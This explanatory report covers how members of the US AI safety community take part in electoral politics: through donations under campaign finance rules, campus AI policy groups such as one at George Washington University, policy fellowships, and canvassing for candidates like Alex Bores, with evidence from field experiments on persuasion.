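# How AI safety researchers take part in US electoral politics: campus groups, donations, candidacies and contact with Congress

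## How AI safety researchers came to electoral politics, and the rules they work under

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Since 2022, some people who do this work in the United States have also taken part in elections. They donate to candidates for Congress, canvass for them door to door or in the street, occasionally run for office, and try to build working relationships with members of Congress and their staff.

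The AI safety community is a loose group made up mostly of technical researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, policy researchers at think tanks, students, and the donors and advocates around them. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per dollar or hour. The community is small, but parts of it have money. In *The AI midterms have already begun* (Transformer, October 2025), Shakeel Hashim attributed this partly to how early its members had joined the industry. The legislators the community supports have a different background. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, had passed more than 100 state laws on many subjects, including AI, before he ran for Congress.

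### From 2022 to the 2026 midterms

- In 2022 Carrick Flynn ran for a House seat in Oregon with effective altruist money behind him and lost; his was the first congressional campaign that the community backed.
- In 2023 AI safety researchers and advocates began to seek out congressional staff and explain the risks to them in person.
- In 2025 Congress fought over preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter, and the Senate struck a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
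- In October 2025 Wiener and Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, announced campaigns for the House in the same week. Each had sponsored AI safety legislation in his own state.
- On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), and San Francisco elected Wiener.

By 2026 opponents of AI regulation were also organized for elections, working through super PACs such as Leading the Future. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), these opponents aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Public First and its allies spent on the other side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put the total for crypto and AI super PACs at $250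 million, of which crypto accounted for about $170 million.

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November's election lost, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Chow links some of the Democratic victories to voters' anger over AI data centres, which may well be right. But Democrats won Congress in the same election, and many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements.

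### Winning a House seat

The House of Representatives has 435 voting members, one per district, and every seat is up for election every two years. A candidate usually has to win a primary, in which a party's voters choose their nominee, and then the general election in November against the other parties' nominees. In many districts, known as safe seats, one party is so dominant that whoever wins its primary is almost certain to win in November.

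A small group's few hundred volunteers or few hundred thousand dollars go further in a primary than in a general election, because far fewer people vote and they can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart. The crypto industry's record in 2026 fits this. White found that its super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of it backing winners. Fairshake, the industry's flagship super PAC, lost three out of four competitive general elections. The PACs chose whom to back, so these results can't show that their money decided any race.

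In California, by contrast, all candidates share one primary ballot, and the top two advance to November even if they belong to the same party. San Francisco's June primary therefore only chose the finalists for Wiener's race, although Transformer had expected the June primaries to settle both his race and Bores's because both seats were safely Democratic. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that Wiener beat a fellow Democrat, Connie Chan, in November, even though Pelosi, who was giving up the seat, had endorsed Chan. Supporters of a candidate in California may therefore have to fund two competitive races, even in a safe seat.

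Safe seats also rarely open, because sitting members seldom lose primaries. KQED noted in *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) that San Francisco had not had an open House seat in nearly four decades. A group that wants to influence who holds such a seat has to be ready when the incumbent leaves, and may not get another chance for decades.

### What happens to a bill

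A new member of Congress gains one vote and the right to introduce bills. The member's staff do most of the work on a bill, particularly a legislative assistant, who advises the member on a set of policy areas. AI may be one of many subjects the assistant covers. The idea for a bill can come from the member, a constituent, a company or an advocacy group. The assistant works out what the member would support, House or Senate lawyers turn it into statutory language, and the office looks for cosponsors, preferably some from the other party.

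Once the member introduces the bill, it goes to one or more committees. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether it gets a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills stop here because the chair never takes them up. If the committee approves the bill, the majority's leaders decide whether it reaches the House floor. The Senate must then pass identical text, and most legislation there needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. If both chambers pass the bill, the president signs or vetoes it.

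Members of Congress can get smaller measures passed by attaching them to large bills that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defence authorisation act. Industry groups know this well. Transformer noted in October 2025 that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had published an analysis of the AI provisions in that year's defence bill, listing the ones it liked.

A small group has the most influence early in the legislative process. One well-informed researcher can matter to a legislative assistant who has a week to form a view on, say, testing requirements for AI models, but can do very little about a floor vote. Influence also depends on which members sit on the relevant committee and which party holds the chair. The chairs will change hands when Democrats take over in January 2027.

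### The legal vehicles

The rules on political money depend on what kind of organisation receives it. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the rules for candidates and political committees and publishes their contributions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, decides what political activity tax-exempt nonprofits may undertake. The dollar limits below come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The restrictions on 501(c)(3) nonprofits come from the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, and those on 501(c)(4) groups come from separate IRS guidance.

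| Vehicle | Who may give | How much (2025–26) | What the public can see | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate committee (the candidate's own campaign) | Citizens, green card holders, PACs, party committees; no money from the treasuries of companies, unions or incorporated nonprofits | $3,500 per election from an individual | Name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in the election cycle | Run the campaign |
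| PAC | Individuals, other PACs, party committees | $5,000 a year from an individual | The same details, above $200 in a calendar year | Give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $5,000 if it qualifies as a "multicandidate" PAC; spend independently without limit |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, PACs | No limit | Its donors, though not always where their money came from | Spend without limit for or against candidates; may not give to them or coordinate with them |
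| 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Anyone | No limit | Usually not its donors | Research, nonpartisan voter education, limited lobbying; nothing for or against a candidate |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Anyone, but foreign money may not go into elections | No limit | Usually not its donors | Lobby without limit on its own issues; some campaigning, if that is not its primary activity |

A direct contribution, or "hard money", is a donation to a candidate committee. One person can give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election, plus another $3,500 if there is a runoff. Transformer reported that many readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular in the community, said they were giving the "$7k max" to Bores and to Wiener. Someone who has reached the limit may not give a friend money to donate to the same candidate, and a company may not use bonuses to reimburse employees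 for their donations. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* treats both as contributions in the name of another. Candidates can put as much of their own money into their campaigns as they like.

Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United* and a related ruling in *SpeechNow* allowed unlimited spending by groups that stay independent of candidates. To count as independent, a group may not plan its advertising "in concert or cooperation with" the campaign, a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*. Super PACs report their donors, but another CRS report, *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, warns that the original source of the money may stay hidden. If a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives to a super PAC, for example, the filing names the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's own donors can remain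 anonymous.

Many AI safety research organisations are 501(c)(3)s, partly because gifts to them are then tax-deductible. A 501(c)(3) is banned from all campaigning. It may publish a voter guide or hold a candidates' forum, but if the guide shows bias toward one candidate, the IRS counts it as intervention and can revoke the organisation's tax exemption. Employees may still donate and campaign on their own time as private citizens. A 501(c)(4), by contrast, may make lobbying its main activity. It may also spend on campaigns as long as these are not its primary activity, though it may owe tax on that spending.

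Other people are likely to find out about a donation to a candidate. According to the FEC's *Individual contributions to federal candidates and committees* (2020), the agency must publish each campaign's report within 48 hours of receiving it. Donations below the $200 disclosure threshold can also become public, because online platforms registered as political committees must disclose every earmarked donation they pass on, whatever its size. Nobody may use the published names for fundraising or commercial purposes, but a journalist, an employer or a congressional office may still look them up.

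### Who may not give, and what federal employees may do

The rule most likely to affect AI safety researchers is the one on foreign nationals, meaning people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders). They may not contribute to any federal, state or local election, which excludes researchers on student and work visas. According to the FEC's *Foreign nationals*, they also may not take part, even indirectly, in anyone else's decisions about election spending, a restriction that is easier to miss. For example, a director of a 501(c)(4) who is on a work visa would have to stay out of the board's discussion of which candidates to support. Citizens who knowingly pass foreign money along also break the law. Foreign nationals may volunteer, as the law firm Wiley notes in *FEC Deadlocks on Foreign National Contributions*.

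Federal contractors may not give either. The FEC explains in *Federal government contractors (2024)* (2024) that this ban covers people with a personal contract, such as a self-employed consultant to a federal agency, who may not give even to a super PAC from the start of negotiations until the work is complete. Employees of a company with a federal contract may give from personal funds, so a researcher at an AI laboratory that sells to the Pentagon can donate.

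The Hatch Act governs civilian employees of the executive branch, including part-timers and people on leave. Most of them may give money, volunteer and make speeches for a candidate in their free time, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Federal Employee Hatch Act Information*. They may not run in a partisan election, ask for contributions, host a fundraiser, or do anything political on duty or in a federal building, including posting on social media in support of a candidate. Employees of the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and similar bodies, and career senior executives across the government, face tighter rules. They may give money and attend rallies but may not campaign for a candidate. A scientist who joins the government to test AI models therefore has to leave before running for Congress. The Act does not cover congressional staff, who are subject to House and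 Senate ethics rules.

Enforcement of campaign finance law has been weak while the community has been most active. The FEC needs four commissioners to issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions. It has two, and has not met in more than a year and a half, as Greenwood reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). More than 300 cases are waiting, and nearly a third of them are close to the five-year statute of limitations. On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate, which will probably confirm them. Violations are still risky because the law stayed in force, the FEC can enforce it once it has a quorum again, and the Justice Department's criminal enforcement continued, as Garrett (2025) explained for the Congressional Research Service. But donors and new groups lost the chance to get an official answer from the commission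 to an unusual question before acting.

### The case for taking part, and the main worry

The general case for electoral work starts with how slowly Congress acts. In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman asks members of the AI safety community who want strict regulation of AI but think elections are pointless how they expect such a law to pass without a political movement behind it. He argues that Congress does not reliably pass even popular measures unless members fear losing their seats. Majorities of Americans have favoured legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. More Americans have favoured than opposed ending the embargo on Cuba since 1999, yet it is still in place. Asbestos has long been known to cause cancer, but regulators had to wait until 2016 for full authority from Congress and banned the chrysotile form only in 2024.

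The examples show that public support is not enough, but they are weaker evidence that electoral pressure is what's missing. Kuperman picked cases of delay and did not look for laws that Congress passed without such pressure. Asbestos is arguably evidence against his view, since Congress did eventually act and he mentions no election campaign that forced it to. Still, Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* noted in February 2026 that Congress had passed no major AI legislation, which fits his pessimism.

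Kuperman's other main point is that opponents of regulation will spend on elections whether or not the community does. This is clearly true, although his figure of "billions" in pledges is far above the $250 million that White counted for AI and crypto together. One commenter was puzzled about whom he was arguing with, since many posts already urged readers to support particular candidates and many organisations already lobbied. The post promotes a presidential run by Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and a major funder of AI safety work, and another commenter objected to this because a ten per cent chance of persuading an ordinary president is better than a one per cent chance of electing a sympathetic one. Kuperman replied that people can do both, and that politicians won't listen until they can see that voters care.

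Some advocates also argue that a movement that waits for a presidential race to enter politics will not know who its supporters are, which messages work or how its candidates tend to fail. These things are hard to learn without campaigning, so they see some value even in a losing House campaign, provided someone records what went wrong.

The main worry is that researchers will lose their nonpartisan standing. Congressional offices in both parties listen to AI safety researchers partly because they seem not to favor either party, and a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate will usually need some from each. Bores and Wiener are both Democrats, and Axios found a growing number of other Democrats building their campaigns around AI regulation. But Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that public hostility to the industry's election spending crossed party lines, so researchers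 have Republican allies to lose. How much one person harms that standing probably depends on how they take part. A $3,500 donation puts the donor's name and employer in a public database where any legislative assistant can find them, while canvassing leaves no such record.

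## Starting a campus group that leads into policy and politics

Many younger members of the AI safety community first learned about the subject in a student group. These groups teach a short introductory course, host talks, and help their most interested members find research or policy work. In 2023 the Anchorage Daily News reported that such groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Dustin Moskovitz funds, was then offering undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year. By July 2026, 37 of the top 100 American universities had a group (Chin and Rodskog, 2026, *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*).

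Chin and Rodskog recruit founders for universities that have no group. They cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. But the survey covered only people who had ended up in the field, so it doesn't show how many students came to a few meetings and then stopped coming.

### How members move from reading to policy work

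Campus groups usually start with a reading group. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team has an eight-week one called the Introductory AI Policy Fellowship. Students discuss how fast AI may progress, how people might misuse it, and whether governments should aim for a pause, American dominance or international cooperation.

The next step is writing, because a student who has only read and talked has nothing to show an employer. Some groups ask members for a policy memo. Yixiong and Parv's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes how Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative instead answered two federal requests for public comment on national AI plans. About a dozen members did this in roughly three weeks, and the effort grew into a standing governance group. Anyone may answer such a request, so this is an easy way for students to do real policy work.

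Visits to Washington let students see the jobs they might apply for. Brown University's *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts* describes a week of classes followed by about four meetings per student in Washington. The students write to their representative and senators, who usually agree to meet constituents. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps technical people move into government, co-hosted a three-day careers workshop in Washington in August 2026. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised it to students in Wisconsin.

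After that, some members look for internships, join a campaign or an advocacy organisation, or apply for a fellowship. The nonprofits Horizon and TechCongress run the two fellowships that matter most for Congress. Both place specialists in offices that might not otherwise have them.

Horizon also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists 2027 pay of $78,000 a year for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows, and more for senior people. Students have fewer options because junior fellows, who typically have no PhD and less than three years of full-time work, may go only to think tanks. The congressional track is for people with more experience or a doctorate.

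TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. It has placed nearly 140 since 2015, many of whom had never worked in government, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. One handles AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and another handles AI and national security for Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican.

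TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of 130 fellows (27%) became full-time congressional staff. Horizon's figure is over 90%, but it includes fellows who took any full-time job in policy or government, so the two rates aren't comparable.

Horizon pays its fellows while they advise the government. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, calls it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon answers that the programme does not exist to pursue particular policies and that the host office directs each fellow's work. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because whoever selects the fellows has some influence over what kind of advice an office hears.

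### One semester at George Washington University

In January 2026 a student at George Washington University (GWU), three blocks from the White House, started the AI Policy Accelerator. He was a mathematics major in his last semester and had spent the previous summer teaching public workshops on AI safety. He wanted more people in government, in both parties, who understood AI. GWU students care a great deal about politics, and the university's few AI courses filled early, but it had no student group on AI policy.

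He asked the president of GWU's chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a national organisation that prepares students for foreign policy and security careers, whether the Accelerator could operate as part of the chapter instead of registering as a new society. This saved work, because GWU's *Student Organization Handbook* (2025) requires a new group to go through a recognition process, sign up at least ten members, and have both a president and a separate financial officer. Joining the chapter gave the Accelerator a mailing list, a social media following and some funding from the start. The Accelerator also took on the chapter's reputation, which a founder who hopes to attract students of all political views should consider before choosing a host.

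Most of the money came from Pathfinder, a fellowship for student organisers run by the nonprofit Kairos, which took over the funding of AI safety groups from Open Philanthropy in 2025 (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). A group first gets $500, then a budget that its leader works out with a mentor. If the group has no legal entity, BERI, a charity, provides the money on a card with a spending limit. Only selected graduate students can get a stipend, and the terms are much less generous than in 2023, when $80,000 was available. Pathfinder took applications again for autumn 2026, and the form takes about an hour.

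The GWU founder had heard of Pathfinder at an effective altruism conference the previous October. Pathfinder gave him calls every other week with a mentor at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation and a four-day retreat in California with other student organisers. It also paid for food, transport and AI subscriptions. The whole semester cost a few thousand dollars at most.

Recruiting took much longer than he had planned. He began only after he got back from the retreat, posting on social media, messaging friends and emailing dozens of professors, and the programme didn't start until late February, about a third of the way through the semester. He suspects that several students who would have joined had already committed to something else. He advises starting at least a month before term. He eventually recruited about five other students, and the team met for 90 minutes every Sunday.

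Speakers from Horizon and TechCongress explained how to get into technology policy. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, lectured on who should govern AI and then took some of the students to dinner. The group also held introductory workshops with pizza. The founder thinks friends and food draw students more than policy does.

The students visited the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's centre for testing AI models. The founder had least expected to arrange this visit, but a friend of a friend worked there. The students got a three-hour tour, including 45 minutes with one of the main authors of NIST's framework for managing AI risks. In April, the founder and seven organisers from other universities, many of whom had met at the Pathfinder retreat, held a four-day conference in Washington for 35 students.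 He had argued against holding it because he thought three months was too short to organise one.

The writing fellowship was the group's least successful program. Twelve students signed up for eight weekly workshops, which were meant to leave each of them with a policy memo good enough for a think tank, but only five finished. Attendance was patchy, students came without having done the reading, and most left the writing until the last minute. The founder doubts that the fellowship was worth anyone's time and would run a reading group instead. A reading group would be easier, but the five who finished the fellowship have a published memo to include in job applications.

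### What the semester produced

The founder had written down his targets in advance, which few organisers do.

| Target in January | Result in May |
|---|---|
| 20 active members | About a dozen regulars; around 50 students came at least once |
| 4 major events | 5 |
| 4 members in technology policy or think tank roles | 3, with 3 more waiting to hear |
| 5 published research papers | 5 |

The papers seem to be the five memos, which the group published in its own newsletter, so that target was easier to meet than it sounds. Members rated the group 8.7 out of 10 in an exit survey, but the founder points out that students who disliked it had left by then.

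He is fairly confident that at least three members are now heading for careers in AI safety or policy because of the group, though he concedes that some of the talented members would have done well without him. He worked about 15 hours a week on the group and the other organisers about five each, which comes to some 560 hours over 14 weeks, or a little under 200 for each changed career. If he is right about the three, the time was well spent, but nobody can check this, and founders are not the best judges of what would have happened without them.

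He was more bothered by what the members had learned. Most of the memos dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and mental health chatbots, and he thinks many members never grasped why people worry about superintelligence. He would give those worries much more room next time. Not everyone would call the memos a failure. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told Anchorage Daily News readers in 2023 that the AI safety movement had "hijacked" the conversation, and she and other critics want more attention on harms that AI already causes.

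The members' lack of technical knowledge is harder to excuse. By May most of them could not have explained what a token or a graphics processor is, and people who work in AI policy tend to notice that. The founder did not feel qualified to teach this material and suggests bringing in computer scientists to do it.

Georgia Tech's group started from the technical side. In 2024–25 it received over 160 applications for its introductory course and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Yixiong and Parv estimate that under 20% of those who take the course become engaged members, which would be at most about 25 people that year, but over 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken it. GWU's dozen regulars out of 50 is a similar proportion, though the numbers are small. A founder who wants ten committed people will probably need to attract at least 50.

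The two groups differ more in what they offered afterwards. Georgia Tech's students could go straight from the course into research projects or technical study groups. The organisers invited promising students to help run the next round and wrote guides for their successors. The GWU group had to replace three of its main organisers, including the founder, after one semester. The founder had chosen a successor and planned to spend the summer preparing her. He says the group probably won't have been worth his time if it folds soon after he leaves.

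### Teaching or campaigning

The Accelerator takes no position on AI policy. Members do not have to believe that AI could cause human extinction, and if the group hosts a Democrat, it aims to host a Republican soon after. This neutrality made it easy to invite a congressional fellowship one day and a think tank scholar the next. It also suits members who hope to work in Congress, since they may want a job with either party.

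Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, as a youth organisation that campaigned on AI. Encode says it now leads a coalition of conservative family groups, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers, and it counts two AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among its victories. In 2026 it joined a petition urging Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, not to cosponsor a bill that would preempt state AI laws. More than 3,800 Massachusetts voters signed the petition.

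Encode shows that students can start an advocacy organisation that lasts, but it is a poor guide to what a campus chapter can do in a semester. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, has a Stanford law degree and previously worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. Advocacy can also make enemies. Few undergraduates would know how to handle a subpoena like the one Calvin received from OpenAI in 2025, which a sheriff's deputy delivered to his home during dinner.

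An educational group seems like the better start for most founders. It can still host advocates, as Harvard's group did when it invited Calvin to speak, and members who want to do more can join an advocacy organisation or a scheme such as Humans in Control's student programme. But a group that promotes no view may produce members who don't share its founder's priorities, as the GWU founder found. An organiser who can't accept that should be open about it and start an advocacy group.

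### What a recognised group may do about candidates

Private universities are generally 501(c)(3)s, so they may not campaign, but their student groups have more freedom. In *Voting and College Political Campaign–Related Activities in America's 250th Year*, a legal guide from the American Council on Education, McDonough (2026) explains that the IRS presumes students' political activity is not the university's. Students may form partisan groups and invite candidates to campus without endangering the university's tax exemption, but they may not raise campaign money on campus or with campus resources.

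Universities can add rules of their own. These are GWU's:

| Activity | Rule for a recognised student group |
|---|---|
| Inviting a candidate to discuss an issue | Allowed, through the normal process for guest speakers |
| Holding a campaign event with a candidate | Allowed with a disclaimer and without university money |
| Phone banking in a university room | Allowed on the same conditions |
| Canvassing | Not on campus; allowed elsewhere with a disclaimer and without the university's money or name |
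| Contributing to a candidate | Not allowed |
| Registering voters | Allowed; if partisan, only with a disclaimer and without university money |

"University money" includes the group's own revenue and anything it gets from the student government. Pathfinder's money would not solve the problem, because BERI is also a 501(c)(3). A group that operates inside another society should be especially careful, because its host holds the registration and could lose it.

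Rules on campus political activity vary between universities. Georgetown Law (2024) lets student organisations host candidates for educational talks but not for campaign events, whereas GWU permits campaign events. McDonough regards canvassing in the open parts of a campus as core political speech. GWU can forbid it because it is a private university, but public universities must respect the First Amendment. A founder should read their university's handbook before inviting a candidate.

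Students can still campaign as individuals. So can professors, and George Washington University's *Political Activity Policy* lets them give their title, but only to identify themselves.

In June 2026, after his exams, Eric Yachbes, a Cornell student who does AI safety research, drove to New York City and spent a weekend campaigning for Alex Bores, a Cornell graduate, outside the university's medical school and in subway stations. He then made the case for Bores in the student newspaper, in a column titled *Cornell, Help Send Alex Bores ’13 to Congress* (Yachbes, 2026). The column ran under his own name, with a note that the paper did not endorse its guest authors' views.

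Most Cornell students live far from Bores's district, so Yachbes aimed his column at those who could help. He pointed out that the district included two Cornell campuses and several thousand alumni households. He explained that only registered Democrats could vote in the primary, gave the deadlines, and asked readers to text friends who lived there or sign up to canvass. Bores narrowly lost. There is no way to tell how many votes the column changed, but it took Yachbes a few days and didn't commit any student group to a candidate.

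### Whether there is time for a policy career

The GWU founder raises the objection that a government career can take a decade or more to build, while AI changes in months. He also suspects that superintelligence is only two or three years away, which makes the objection stronger. The assumption behind his group that he trusts least is that sending students into policy careers will do much good.

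He replies that AI may take longer than he expects, which would give today's students time to advance in their careers, and that a few well-placed people can make a large difference. To support the second point, he cites the claim that about a dozen activists defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

The first reply is sound but limited. The second weakens his case, because the people in his example were activists. If they did defeat the moratorium, that is a reason to start a group like Encode.

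The decade applies mainly to senior posts, and people can get close to a legislative assistant's work much sooner. Someone who applied to Horizon in August 2026 could expect an offer by the end of November, remote training from January and to be working in Washington by the following summer. Horizon also runs a career accelerator with up to $100,000 in funding per participant. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) quotes a past participant who had imagined that moving into policy would take years. Chin and Rodskog say that top students often go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months, though they mean AI safety jobs in general.

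This answer works much better for graduate students and working engineers than for the undergraduates most groups recruit. A 20-year-old who joined the GWU group in 2026 can't use Horizon's congressional track for several years. Congressional offices do hire new graduates as interns and junior staff, but people in those jobs rarely have much say over policy. Commenting on the Georgia Tech account, an organiser at the University of Chicago estimated that a beginner needs three years or more to reach a good research organisation. The organiser thought student groups made most sense if there were at least five years left.

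Georgia Tech's organisers have therefore shifted effort from advertising to undergraduates towards recruiting graduate students, many of whom only need to redirect their research. A policy group that expects AI to move fast could likewise recruit first from graduate programmes in law, public policy and computer science. Undergraduates who share that expectation may do more good by taking part in the next election than through a career that starts after it.

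## Volunteering for candidates and organising voters

Almost anyone in the AI safety community can volunteer, including students with no money to give and researchers on visas who are not allowed to donate. Some canvass for a candidate in the last weeks of a race, and others build local groups that they hope will outlast any one election. Political scientists have measured the effects of canvassing in dozens of experiments, but most local AI groups are too new to have much of a record.

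### A few weeks on the street

Canvassing takes little preparation. Chorus for Bores' *Weekday Canvassing (Afternoon)* advertised a shift for Alex Bores's House campaign in New York, where an experienced canvasser would prepare newcomers, and 14 people went. Volunteers can't knock on doors in the apartment buildings where most people in Manhattan live, so they stood on street corners and at farmers' markets. They checked early on that a passer-by was a registered Democrat from the district, then talked about Bores and offered a flyer. If the person liked him, they asked for contact details so someone could send a reminder once voting began.

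One resident of the district had spent about 160 hours canvassing for various campaigns since 2020, and worked about five shifts for Bores in a month. In an account he posted online before the primary, he reported having four to eight persuasive conversations an hour, and said about 90% of the voters he talked to stayed for a full conversation about AI. He said he had never seen this with any other issue. Canvassers usually have to find out what a voter cares about and connect it to the candidate. He concluded that voters had become surprisingly willing to discuss existential risk, the possibility that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that volunteers should bring it up more.

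His count is weak evidence of votes. He called a conversation persuasive if he judged that it had made the voter at least 15% more likely to choose Bores and the voter also took a leaflet or gave a name and zip code. A polite person could take a leaflet and still vote for someone else, and he could not check because the ballot is secret. People who stop for a stranger with flyers also differ from those who walk past. In *101 humans of New York on the risks of AI*, a volunteer who surveyed residents about AI deliberately went to poorer neighbourhoods, but suspected that the people who answered were still the wealthier ones in each.

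Some commenters doubted that Bores's voters were talking about existential risk. One argued that most people who dislike AI object to how companies, governments and employers use it. When such a voter agrees that "we could lose control" of AI, they may mean that ordinary people have no say over it, and may never have thought about AI itself taking over. The canvasser replied that he wasn't asking anyone to worry more about extinction than about unemployment. He thought shared alarm was enough to start a conversation about Bores's safety agenda. That's a sensible way to win a vote, but a legislator can't learn much from it about whether constituents want laws against AI takeover.

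### What the experiments found

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine studies of their own. Their own studies examined door-to-door canvassing by Working America, a national organisation. In most of them, Working America first recruited voters to an online survey that covered many subjects besides politics. Canvassers then visited them and, after identifying the right person at the door, delivered either a pitch for a candidate or a placebo message. Later surveys asked both groups whom they supported. Because the pitch was assigned at random and both groups contained only people who had come to the door, the researchers could attribute a difference in support to the pitch.

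In general elections they found almost no persuasion. Their best guess from the existing experiments was that contact within two months of election day wins over about one voter in 800. When they included their own studies, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). Canvassing earlier in the year sometimes persuaded voters, but the effect wore off. In Ohio, a canvass that began in late August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the gain had disappeared by election day.

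Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that party labels largely determine how people vote in a general election. By the autumn, voters know which party they prefer and have already heard most of what a canvasser could tell them. In a primary the candidates share a party, so a conversation can have more effect. Working America's canvass for a candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary raised support by about 11 points when measured a week later, nearly three times the average in other primary experiments. The estimate was still nine points in the last week of the campaign, although by then it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

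Bores's primary was therefore the kind of race where canvassing can work. Scott Wiener's November general election in San Francisco probably was too, because his opponent was also a Democrat. Volunteers who can choose between campaigns may have more effect in races like these.

Campaigns can sometimes find persuadable voters in an ordinary general election, but doing so is expensive. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how Working America ran early experiments to find which groups responded, then sent its canvassers to them. In one state, this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition would have. A few dozen volunteers who join a campaign in its last month can't run such experiments themselves.

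### What 100 hours are worth

Tom Smith, another volunteer for Bores, tried to correct for canvassers' optimism in *Gears for political races*, which he posted on LessWrong shortly before the primary. Canvassers he asked tended to say they persuaded about one person an hour. He estimated that a good canvasser actually gained a third of a vote an hour and a poor one a tenth.

Smith assumes about three meaningful conversations an hour. A typical one might raise an undecided voter's chance of choosing Bores from 50% to 70%. He halves this gain because the voter may stay at home or may have overstated how much they changed their mind, which leaves 0.1 votes per conversation and 0.3 per hour. A commenter who had canvassed for more than 40 hours gave a range of 0.1 to 0.8.

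The experiments measured effects per voter reached, so calculating an hourly effect requires assuming how many voters a canvasser reaches in an hour. The experimental rows below use Smith's figure of three.

| Basis of the estimate | Conversations in 100 hours | Votes per conversation | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York canvasser's own count, at 15 points each | 400–800 | 0.15 | 60–120 |
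| Smith | 300 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Philadelphia primary, one week later | 300 | 0.11 | 33 |
| Average of other primary experiments | 300 | about 0.04 | about 12 |
| General elections, final two months | 300 | 0.006 | about 2 |

Smith's figure matches the most successful primary canvass that Kalla and Broockman ran and is more than double the average, so it looks optimistic but possible. The figures in the experimental rows could be too low, because the researchers counted everyone canvassers reached while Smith counts only meaningful conversations, or too high, because the surveys measured support and many supporters never vote. Ten to 30 votes per 100 hours seems a fair expectation for a contested primary. The New York canvasser's own numbers work out to several times that, far above any average in the experiments.

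In a general election, reminding supporters to vote may be a better use of time than trying to persuade people. Working America's canvass in North Carolina in 2016 raised turnout by nearly two percentage points. If 100 hours of work reached 300 people who already supported the candidate, an effect of that size would add about six votes, three times as many as persuasion would.

### How far a large group could go

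Smith argues that small numbers of votes matter more often than people think. He calculates that about 2% of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer, excluding California, Washington and Louisiana because of their unusual rules. One commenter looked for a close race in the San Francisco Bay Area and found a 2024 House primary in which two candidates tied for second place, which was enough for a spot on the November ballot.

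Smith estimated that 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Gaining those votes would take 750 hours of volunteering at a third of a vote per hour, or about 2,100 hours at the average effect in the primary experiments.

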